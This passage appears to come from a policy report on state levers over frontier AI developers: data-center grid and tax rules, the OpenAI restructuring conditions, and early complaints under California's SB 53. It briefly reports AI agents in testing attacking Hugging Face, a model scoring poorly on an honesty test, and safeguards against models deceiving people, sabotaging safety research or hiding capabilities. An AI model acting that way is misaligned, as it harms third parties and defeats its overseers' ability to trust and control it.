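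Electricity is the hardest of these to find elsewhere. PJM Interconnection, which runs the power grid across 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, expects peak demand to rise by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030. Data centers account for 30 of those gigawatts, according to the *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the transmission of power between states.

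### What states have done

Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025 to protect its grid from large new users. When a power shortage forces utilities to cut off customers, data centers must accept being among them, Utility Dive reported. This rule covers non-critical users that connect directly to the transmission grid after December 31, 2025, and the utility should coordinate the cutoff with the customer where feasible, according to Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*. The law also imposes fees for studying a new connection and makes large users share the cost of the connection.

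A utility can make such a cut within minutes, but has to restore power once the emergency ends. The state's utility commission decided the first test case on July 24, 2026, when it approved a data center that would share a site with a power plant. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* reports that the plant's capacity doesn't limit how much power the data center may have to give up. If a 300-megawatt data center sits beside a 200-megawatt plant, the state can order a cut of more than 200 megawatts. The law doesn't seem to have deterred the industry from building in Texas, where the cost of the data-center tax break is still growing.

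Ohio chose to charge data centers more. AEP Ohio, the utility that serves Columbus, had stopped signing new data-center contracts in central Ohio because it worried about the grid's capacity. In May 2024 it asked the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) for a special tariff, a binding schedule of prices and conditions. The proceeding took 14 months, according to JD Supra's *Regulating the Surge*. PUCO (2025) then adopted a settlement that AEP Ohio had reached with the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate and others.

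AEP Ohio's tariff requires large new data centers to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, according to Power Magazine's *Regulator Approves AEP Ohio’s Landmark Data Center Tariff*. A company that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 40 pays for 85. It must also post collateral and pay a fee if it leaves early. In April 2026 the commission also approved a minimum monthly charge for new data centers, according to WYSU's *State utilities commission approves AEP Ohio rate changes* (2026).

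Companies did respond to the Ohio tariff. Within months, AEP Ohio reported that data centers' requests for power had fallen from about 30 gigawatts to 13. The tariff probably removed many projects that nobody would have built, because developers often request power in several places for a single project, and a request costs them little until they have to commit money. The drop therefore doesn't mean that companies canceled half of the data centers they planned in Ohio.

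*Data centers dominated 2026 session* (Priest, 2026) reports that Arizona's 2026 budget froze the state's sales-tax exemption for data centers through 2029. The freeze makes building in Arizona more expensive but doesn't require companies to do anything, and it is too early to tell whether it has sent any project elsewhere. *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* (Collins, 2026) reports that losing such an exemption could add upwards of 7% to a data center's cost. On a $10 billion project, 7% is $700 million, or 700 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53.

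New York acted fastest. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that immediately paused certain state environmental permits for data centers able to use 50 megawatts or more. The pause lasts until a state agency finishes studying the industry's effects. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). The order exempts data centers used mainly for purposes such as manufacturing, medical care and education.

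Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* reports that the state environmental agency has stopped reviewing incomplete applications, so a company that had finished its paperwork was in a much better position than one that hadn't. The moratorium halted $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). Those projects are late, and some companies may simply wait. Compute Forecast's *New York Banned Data Centers* reports that at least one very large project escaped the pause, but Compute Forecast is a trade site and the claim needs better evidence.

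### Could a state use these powers to enforce AI rules?

None of these four measures depends on how a company trains, tests or releases its models. New York's order concerns the grid, water, environmental review and benefits to local communities, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). Washington State Governor Bob Ferguson wants the most comprehensive data-center regulations in the country. Robinson's account of his plan covers electricity costs, water, clean energy and public disclosure, but does not mention models.

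No state appears to have passed or proposed a law that ties power, land or tax breaks to compliance with AI-safety rules. There could be an exception, since legislators have filed more than 300 bills on data centers, according to Linklaters' *New York Becomes First U.S. State to Impose a Statewide Data Center*.

Without such a law, an agency can normally refuse a permit only for reasons that its own statute allows. A water regulator can reject a data center that would drain a river, but it would probably lose in court if it rejected one because the tenant had published a vague safety framework. Utilities also have a general duty to serve customers in their territory on equal terms. A utility commission can set higher rates for data centers because they cost the grid more, but it would have trouble justifying a higher rate for one developer than for its neighbor, for the same electricity,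 because of a poor safety record.

A legislature could add AI safety requirements to these statutes, most easily to those that grant tax exemptions. No company has a right to an exemption, and states already attach conditions to them, typically a minimum investment or number of jobs. A state could require a data center's owner to certify each year that any frontier developer using the building had published a safety framework and followed it. The condition would still have to be constitutional. For example, a state can't use a tax break to make a company give up its freedom of speech, and developers might argue that some disclosure rules do that.

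The state would then have to check the certificates, and Texas has struggled to check much simpler conditions. Cobler (2026), in *Texas’ multibillion-dollar sales tax exemption for data centers is growing*, reported that the state had audited only 20 of the 138 data centers that qualified for its tax break, and that six of the 20 were out of compliance. At the same rate, about 35 of the other 118 would be breaking the rules, although auditors may have started with the most suspicious cases. Tax auditors who can count jobs and read invoices still can't tell whether a developer tested a model properly.

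The company that gets the tax break is often not the one that trains the model. Other companies own the buildings at OpenAI's first Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, and at the Amazon complex in Indiana that Anthropic uses. A penalty on the owner would reach the developer only through the lease, and the owner may be unable to find out what its tenant is doing with the chips.

Both developers have their headquarters in San Francisco, which exposes them to SB 53. But California can't cut power to a data center in Abilene or withdraw a tax exemption that Texas granted. Texas could do both if a statute authorized it, but it has no obvious reason to enforce California's law. These powers would help enforce a safety rule only if the state with the data center shared the goals of the state that wrote the rule, or passed a rule of its own.

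Developers can also move a training run to another state. They regularly save copies of the model during training, so if one site loses power, they can resume from the latest copy at another site, provided it has enough free chips. Few developers keep thousands of chips idle, so losing a major site would delay their work. They could still finish the model elsewhere and sell it to people in the state that cut the power.

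Cutting power is also a crude punishment for a bad safety report, since the same building may run a hospital's records system or another developer's chatbot. A state would do better to use its control over power for problems at the data center itself. For example, it might require good security against model theft as a condition of building there. Inspectors could check locks and access records without judging how a model behaves.

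### The federal share of the grid

States share control of electricity with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). The Federal Power Act gives FERC authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales, while states regulate sales to final customers. A data center buys power as a final customer but may connect directly to the interstate grid, so both FERC and the state can claim authority.

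In October 2025 the US Energy Department asserted that FERC had jurisdiction over large users' connections to the grid and asked it to speed them up, according to White & Case. This would have been a major change. The Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom* notes that FERC had never claimed authority over retail customers' connections.

FERC has moved cautiously since then. In December 2025 it ordered PJM to offer new kinds of transmission service to data centers that share a site with a power plant. It also affirmed that states have "exclusive authority" over the terms of retail sales and the siting of generators, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*.

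On June 18, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered PJM and the country's five other federally regulated grid operators to justify their rules for large users or propose better ones. FERC claimed exclusive authority over the studies that determine whether the grid can serve a new data center and what upgrades that would require. It suggested that these studies should take 60 to 90 days in PJM. States still decide the terms of retail sales, which companies may sell power to a data center, and where the data center may go, as Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026) explains. FERC stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted, according to Sorg and Paullin's *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (2026).

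FERC then defended state authority against PJM, a grid operator that had proposed cutting power to large users that hadn't brought matching new generation. On October 9 FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). FERC did accept PJM's definition of a large load and a registry of such users (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Practice*). By mid-November the grid operators had filed new proposals. PJM now wants to study new power plants and large users together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

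A state that wanted to delay an AI company's data center would therefore have to use the retail contract or the building site, because it couldn't do so through the federal transmission study. FERC's rules also forbid undue discrimination in transmission service, so a grid operator could hardly give a data center lower priority because of its tenant's safety record.

The line between federal and state authority could still shift. In June, FERC declined to decide how far its authority over large users extends, and it left a separate rulemaking open for regions that have no grid operator. Texas is less exposed to a change than other states because most of it is on its own grid, which is largely outside FERC's control. It has the most freedom of any state to regulate data centers' electricity and has mostly used that freedom to attract them.

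### Competition for investment and the shortage of power

Companies know that states compete for data centers. Texas gives up more than $1 billion a year through its tax exemption for data centers, which will soon be the most expensive of its kind in the country, according to *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break* (Cobler and Mahajan, 2026). Taylor (2026) reported in *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive* that Virginia introduced the first statewide tax on data centers' electricity use in 2026 but kept an exemption worth about a billion dollars. The state evidently wanted more money from the industry without driving it away.

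Other businesses may also resist. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *PUCO Approves Data Center Tariff, Opens Door to Discriminatory Tariffs* (2025) argued that the Ohio tariff rested on too little evidence and would discourage investment. Manufacturers also use a lot of electricity, so they could face similar tariffs if the commission started to single out heavy users.

The shortage of power strengthens the states' position. By May 2026, data centers were seeking nearly 12 gigawatts in New York, more than 8 of which joined the queue in 2025. A company that leaves for another state may have to start at the back of a new queue. Restrictions have also become more common, which makes it harder for companies to play states against each other. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that lawmakers in 14 states have introduced bills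 to restrict new data centers, although most of the limits in force are local. Maine's legislature approved a statewide moratorium before New York had one, but the governor vetoed it.

A state also gains bargaining power as a project proceeds. Before construction, the company can still choose another site, so the state has to offer attractive terms. Once the company has spent billions on a building, it can't easily leave, and in Ohio it would owe an exit fee if it did. Political scientists who study foreign mines and oil fields call this an obsolescing bargain, because the terms that attracted an investor become less secure after the investor has spent the money. American law limits how far a state can exploit this because it protects existing contracts and permits. A state that wants safety commitments should therefore get them in writing before it approves the project.

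Scarcity seems to have given states the stronger position in 2026, at least over electricity bills. Ohio made data centers commit to paying for their power, and Arizona and New York decided they could accept losing some investment. It would be harder to persuade a state to take the same risk for AI safety, because most of the people protected would live elsewhere. Ohio's households benefit if data centers pay for new power lines, but the state could lose investment mainly for other people's benefit if it made data centers prove that their tenants' models are safe.

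## OpenAI's restructuring: conditions set by California and Delaware

California and Delaware obtained safety conditions from OpenAI in October 2025, when the company needed both attorneys general to accept its plan to reorganize its business. Neither state had to pass an AI law first, because OpenAI had started as a charity and state attorneys general oversee charities. No state appears to have used its control over electricity or land to make an AI developer accept such conditions.

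### Why two attorneys general had a say

OpenAI was founded in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, benefits all of humanity. It later set up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control.

A charity's assets must stay in charitable use, but the people they are meant to help can rarely sue. In Delaware, the attorney general represents those beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

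California had authority over OpenAI because the company operates there, and the state's charity-supervision law covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California, according to the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), its eventual agreement with OpenAI. In December 2024, a deputy attorney general wrote to the company that its assets were "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose" and asked what they were worth and how OpenAI planned to transfer them, according to The Markup's *California is investigating OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company* (2025).

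### From the first plan to the agreements

OpenAI's 2024 plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business and made the business a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' profits. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review on October 9, 2024, and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. She wanted the nonprofit to keep control and get a fair financial deal, and she didn't want profits to dilute the safety mission.

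Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival, was already suing to stop the change. Jennings disclosed her investigation to the federal court hearing his case, according to Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could supervise the charity without joining Musk's suit. He declined to join because his office didn't see how the suit served the public interest, according to Tong's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

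In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations pressed California's attorney general to act. Their *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused OpenAI of letting charitable assets be diverted for private profit. OpenAI replied in May, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), that the petition advanced "serious misconceptions". By then the company had dropped the most contested part of its plan and announced that the nonprofit would control the new corporation.

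Jennings credits this change to prompting by her and Bonta. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, also acknowledged that the company had changed its plan in discussion with the two states. Bonta signed his agreement on October 27, and Jennings issued a "statement of no objection" the next day. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the business.

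### The conditions

Both states required the Foundation to keep the sole power to appoint the business's directors, and the power to remove them. Under the California agreement, the Foundation holds these powers through special shares, and the business needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell its main assets.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can stop a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the business's board but can attend its meetings. On safety and security issues, the business's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

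These terms give the attorneys general information, but not the power to stop a release. In Delaware, Jennings gets advance notice of significant governance changes. In California, senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, the business must publish a report on its mission at least once a year, and the Foundation must give Bonta 21 days' written notice before agreeing to certain major changes.

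| Condition in California | How the state could notice a breach | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Foundation controls the business | 21 days' notice of a change of control | The Foundation may choose to give up its special shares |
| The safety committee can halt releases | Notice of material changes to the committee's authority | The committee decides whether to use its power |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety issues | Meetings with managers, or a subpoena | Directors' motives are hard to prove |
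| A second director serves only the Foundation within a year | Public lists of both boards | The other directors can serve on both boards |
| Headquarters stay in California | 21 days' notice of a move | The promise yields to the mission and the directors' legal duties |

Twenty-one days is short compared with the 384 that Jennings spent on the original transaction. However, the 21 days don't start until the Foundation has supplied all the material facts, and Bonta can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. He has no veto, so he would have to ask a court to stop a change he objected to.

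Disputes under the California agreement go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The agreement sets no fine for a breach, so Bonta would probably ask the judge to order OpenAI to comply, and the company would risk contempt if it refused. OpenAI can't end the agreement without Bonta's consent. Jennings made her conditions part of her decision not to object, and she could presumably enforce them in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears disputes about corporations and charities.

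A court could easily decide whether OpenAI had appointed a director on time, but it would have more trouble applying the rule about safety decisions. If the business cut a month of testing to launch before a rival, the directors could call that a product decision, in which they may consider profit. The state would then have to show that it was really a decision about safety.

### Have the states used them?

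Neither state appears to have gone to court over the 2025 conditions. Delaware Attorney General Jennings served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in the fall of 2026, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026). That July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It isn't clear whether Jennings is investigating a breach of the conditions or a violation of some law.

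In November, the California Attorney General sued the OpenAI Foundation and the business over the same attack, but brought the case under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. Unlike the 2025 agreement, the unfair-competition law provides for civil penalties. The attack also came from models in testing, while the clearest power in the agreement is to stop a release. The safety committee also oversees development, so it could have required stricter tests, but the agreement doesn't say how strict they must be.

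OpenAI met at least one condition about six weeks before the deadline. In September 2026, it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the Foundation's board but not to the business's. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published on the agreement's first anniversary, calls this the bare minimum. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards, so if the Foundation wanted to replace the business's board, most of its directors would be voting to remove themselves.

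The review also claims that the agreement requires OpenAI to staff the safety committee properly, but the agreement doesn't mention staff for the committee. It requires the business to give the Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation makes the final decision about what it needs. A committee that lacked staff could therefore demand them through the Foundation. It is harder to say whether it would, because the two boards share so many directors.

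### Why OpenAI settled

OpenAI had to complete the restructuring by the end of 2025 to secure all of a $40 billion investment led by SoftBank, Fortune reported. By September, investors had tied about $19 billion to the new structure, according to *'Catastrophic' Stakes* (Ticong, 2025). Either attorney general could have sued to block the plan, and even a weak case might have lasted past the deadline.

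In Becker's terms, a 10% chance of losing $19 billion is an expected loss of $1.9 billion, or 1,900 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. OpenAI's exposure was probably smaller, because the investors might have extended the deadline instead of withdrawing. But even a 1% chance would have meant an expected loss of $190 million, more than many years of lawyers' fees.

The deadline also made delay hurt OpenAI, which couldn't collect all of its money while the states were still deciding. Delay usually helps the company. Tesla could keep using the word "Autopilot" while its case dragged on, and xAI could run its turbines while the NAACP waited for a ruling. California and Delaware had taken more than a year over their review of OpenAI, and they didn't have to prove that anyone had broken the law.

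A trial would have been risky for the states too. A judge might have ruled that OpenAI could end the nonprofit's control by paying a fair price for it, and the states would then have lost their influence over the new structure. By settling, they got conditions that a court might never have ordered, but they gave up the chance to stop the restructuring altogether.

### The threat to leave California

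In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving California if the state obstructed its restructuring, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI denied any such plan. "We are proud to be a California-based company," it said in a statement quoted in Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025).

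Leaving California would have solved little for OpenAI. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings would still have had authority over its nonprofit, which was incorporated in Delaware. California could have argued that it already supervised the charity's assets and that moving them wouldn't end that supervision. And while Uber only had to truck its test cars to Arizona, OpenAI would have had to relocate or replace much of its research staff within a few months, with its financing at risk.

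Bonta still seems to have worried that OpenAI might leave California, or at least to have thought a promise to stay was worth announcing. The first promise in the California agreement is that the headquarters of both the Foundation and the business will stay in the state. Bonta listed it among his achievements in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

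According to the agreement, OpenAI contributes more than $1 billion a year to California's economy. A California official has good reason to protect that contribution, but it has little to do with whether a charity's assets benefit humanity. An attorney general who badly wants a company to stay may accept weaker terms. Nobody has shown that Bonta accepted weaker terms for this reason, and OpenAI could have wanted to stay anyway.

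OpenAI could also easily get out of its promise not to move, which doesn't apply if moving would help the Foundation advance its mission or if the directors' duties under Delaware law require it. OpenAI would have to give 21 days' notice, which would allow Bonta to object in public and perhaps in court, but the agreement doesn't let him forbid the move.

### Are the conditions too weak?

Critics attacked the agreements immediately. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Keeping the nonprofit in charge changes little if it never disagrees with the company. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) also described objections from experts and advocates.

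In May 2026 a coalition of labor, philanthropic and civic groups asked Bonta to revisit the agreement. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) says evidence from the trial of Musk's lawsuit suggests that OpenAI withheld important facts from Bonta. The coalition wants an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

Bonta promised not to object on the condition that OpenAI had given him accurate and complete information. If the coalition is right, he could argue that the promise no longer binds him. But undoing the restructuring now would be much harder than blocking it in 2025 would have been, because investors have bought shares on the understanding that it was final, and a judge would be reluctant to take those shares away. More realistically, Bonta could threaten to sue in order to get stronger conditions, such as more directors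 who serve only the Foundation.

The conditions are better than OpenAI's first proposal, which would have ended the nonprofit's control entirely. They also give state officials a permanent way to ask questions. On paper the safety committee is quite powerful, since few companies let a separate board stop a product that management wants to sell. But it is a weak substitute for a regulator because OpenAI's own nonprofit chooses its members.

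### Which other companies could a state reach this way?

Most frontier developers have never been charities, so a state couldn't use charity law to impose a safety committee on them. Anthropic, like OpenAI's business, is a Delaware public benefit corporation with offices in San Francisco, but it has always been a for-profit company, and Jennings has no charitable assets to protect there. Google and Meta are ordinary corporations.

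Even with OpenAI, the states had the most influence before they approved the deal. They can still supervise the Foundation, and a future change of control would bring OpenAI back to Bonta with another transaction to complete. Between such transactions, a state that wants something new from the company has to persuade it or sue.

An official with authority over a merger or a transfer of assets might obtain similar promises from another developer, but the conditions would have to relate to the official's legal role. Safety was part of OpenAI's charitable mission, which gave Jennings and Bonta a reason to negotiate over model releases. An official reviewing a merger for its effect on competition would have a harder time justifying a requirement that the buyer have a safety committee.

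### Does a stock-market listing give states the same power?

A company preparing to list its shares also has a target date and investors to reassure. In June 2026, days after OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing, news broke that 42 state attorneys general were investigating its treatment of users (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). Several states had sent a subpoena (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). The timing may have been a coincidence, but an open investigation by most of the country's attorneys general is awkward to explain to investors.

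States can't block a listing by withholding approval, however, because federal law has barred them since 1996 from requiring their own registration of shares listed on a national exchange. They can still pursue fraud. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, leaves the timing of the registration's approval to the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). When ten state attorneys general wanted closer scrutiny of the business dealings of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, before OpenAI's listing, they wrote to the SEC, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

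A listing exposes a company to more lawsuits, because investors can sue if it misleads them about a serious risk. Anthropic's filing has more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning in the filing that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

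Such warnings protect Anthropic against investors who later say it hid the danger, but they could also help a state. An attorney general could compare them with what the company tells customers, and Anthropic could hardly argue in court that nobody had foreseen a serious accident. A listed company would also have to tell investors about any state investigation or new state law that threatened a large part of its revenue, and its share price might fall long before a court ruled.

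Listing also makes it easier for shareholders to enforce a public benefit corporation's duty to consider its mission. Under Delaware law, shareholders normally need 2% of the shares to sue over that duty, which would cost $10 billion in a company worth $500 billion. If the company is listed, $2 million worth of shares is enough. The case would still be difficult, because directors have wide discretion in weighing the mission against profit.

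Anthropic's shareholders will have less influence through voting, because the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special share, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Investors worried about a dispute with California could sell their shares but probably couldn't replace the board.

Anthropic also needs the listing less urgently than OpenAI needed its restructuring. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand and that its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. It will eventually need more money because it has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, but it could probably wait several months for a state investigation to end. A state would have more influence over a developer that was running out of cash and couldn't raise more until the investigation ended.

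## California's frontier AI law in its first year

California could bargain with OpenAI in 2025 because the company needed the attorney general's consent to a deal. SB 53 applies to every developer of a large enough model, including those that never need the state's consent. But the law lets developers write most of the safety rules that California can enforce against them, so they can choose weaker ones.

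By early December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, had accused OpenAI of violating it in four model releases, which OpenAI denied. There was no public sign that California had sought a penalty from anyone under the law.

### What SB 53 requires

The law covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. Ten thousand chips, each performing a quadrillion operations a second, would reach that number in about 116 days. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts too, so a small lab can qualify as large because of its parent company's revenue.

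A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects the model's weights from theft, and how it uses outside evaluators. The focus is catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

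SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of safety for models. A developer can also lawfully change its framework at any time, including by dropping a promise it no longer wants to keep, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. It must also regularly send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

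Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a punishment, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also offer an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to the person who made the report.

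These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who trains models and happens to notice something alarming may not be covered. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations, so "illusion" is too strong. But that law is less useful to someone who reports a danger that involves no violation, and SB 53 leaves many dangers to the developer's judgment.

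Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. They apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and tell the truth about their risks, but the act sets no penalty if they don't.

SB 53 mentions injunctions only in whistleblower cases. The attorney general could probably seek one in other cases under California's unfair-competition law, which covers any "unlawful" business practice, because SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place. The act also overrides any local law on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco can't regulate how OpenAI and Anthropic manage it, even though both have their headquarters there.

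### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI wrote in the system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, that this was the first model it was treating as "High" capability in cybersecurity. That rating comes from its Preparedness Framework, a policy that sorts models by the severe harm they could do. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

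The Midas Project said OpenAI had left out safeguards that its framework required for a High model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Those safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it needed the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said its tests and experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

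Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and said they didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article from the Midas Project itself, that two other commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, agreed with Calvin. The Midas Project also argued that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work, so OpenAI could hardly be sure that the new one lacked autonomy.

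If the wording was unclear, OpenAI could easily have amended the framework before releasing the model, which weakens its position. Instead, it explained what it had meant in the system card that announced the release. SB 53 allows a good-faith defense only for false statements, not for failing to follow a framework. Good faith might still reduce the penalty, and a judge could be reluctant to impose a large one over an unclear sentence that the company had written voluntarily.

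The parties might also have disagreed about which document was binding. OpenAI didn't publish the framework it now uses to comply with SB 53 until May. It could argue that the Preparedness Framework had no legal force in February, but it would then have to point to another framework it had published, because the law had required one since January.

A representative of the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law, but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation.

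### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project made a second complaint in September about the releases of a GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6, and GPT-6 Astra. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, says OpenAI's May framework committed it to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. None of the system cards for the three releases mentioned a tier.

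OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to less than the complaint suggests. Under the framework, OpenAI estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It defines no tiers for harmful manipulation because it is still working out how to assess that risk. OpenAI promises to publish details of its assessments in system cards or elsewhere when it launches a model, but it doesn't expressly promise to publish a tier.

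For cyber offense, OpenAI can also argue that it published the same information under another name. It rated Astra "critical" under the Preparedness Framework, meaning the model could carry out advanced cyberattacks on its own. Tier 3 in the newer framework describes much the same ability.

OpenAI has less of an excuse on loss of control. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess that risk, so OpenAI can't point to an equivalent rating. The newer framework calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, but it also states without qualification that OpenAI currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. SB 53 requires developers to summarize such assessments and their results in the transparency report for each new model. OpenAI should therefore have published a summary if it assessed the risk, and it appears to have broken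 its own framework if it didn't.

The developer might have published the assessment somewhere other than the system cards, or redacted it to protect security. The act allows such redactions but normally requires developers to describe and justify them.

OpenAI told Forlini that it was confident it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its safety work and said that the newer *Frontier Governance Framework* explained how that work fits specific regulations. It had described the two documents similarly when it published the newer one. But the *Frontier Governance Framework* also states that it is OpenAI's framework under California's act, so OpenAI has to follow it.

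### Other developers

Gallagher makes similar complaints about Google, xAI and Anthropic, though she doesn't present them as violations of SB 53. On February 12, 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Google first said that its evaluations of the older model applied, then added that it had done more tests and that these confirmed the update was safe.

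A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a safety report. Gallagher suspects that the update was already running on this new model. If so, Google may have had to publish a transparency report on February 12, because SB 53 requires one when a developer releases a new model or substantially modifies an old one. Outside groups can only guess which model Google used, but a regulator could settle the question quickly by asking the company.

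xAI's case predates the law. In August 2025 it said it wouldn't release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model meant for coding. Under SB 53, the attorney general could seek a penalty for breaking a promise this specific.

Anthropic avoided that problem before the law took effect. It published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 that defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them, according to Gallagher. Its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary, and in February 2026 Anthropic removed that policy's central promise, to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds.

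OpenAI has also separated its legal document from its main safety policy. This is a predictable response to SB 53, which penalizes companies for breaking precise promises but not for making vague ones. Neither company can completely ignore its voluntary policy, because falsely claiming to follow it could still count as a misleading statement about managing catastrophic risk.

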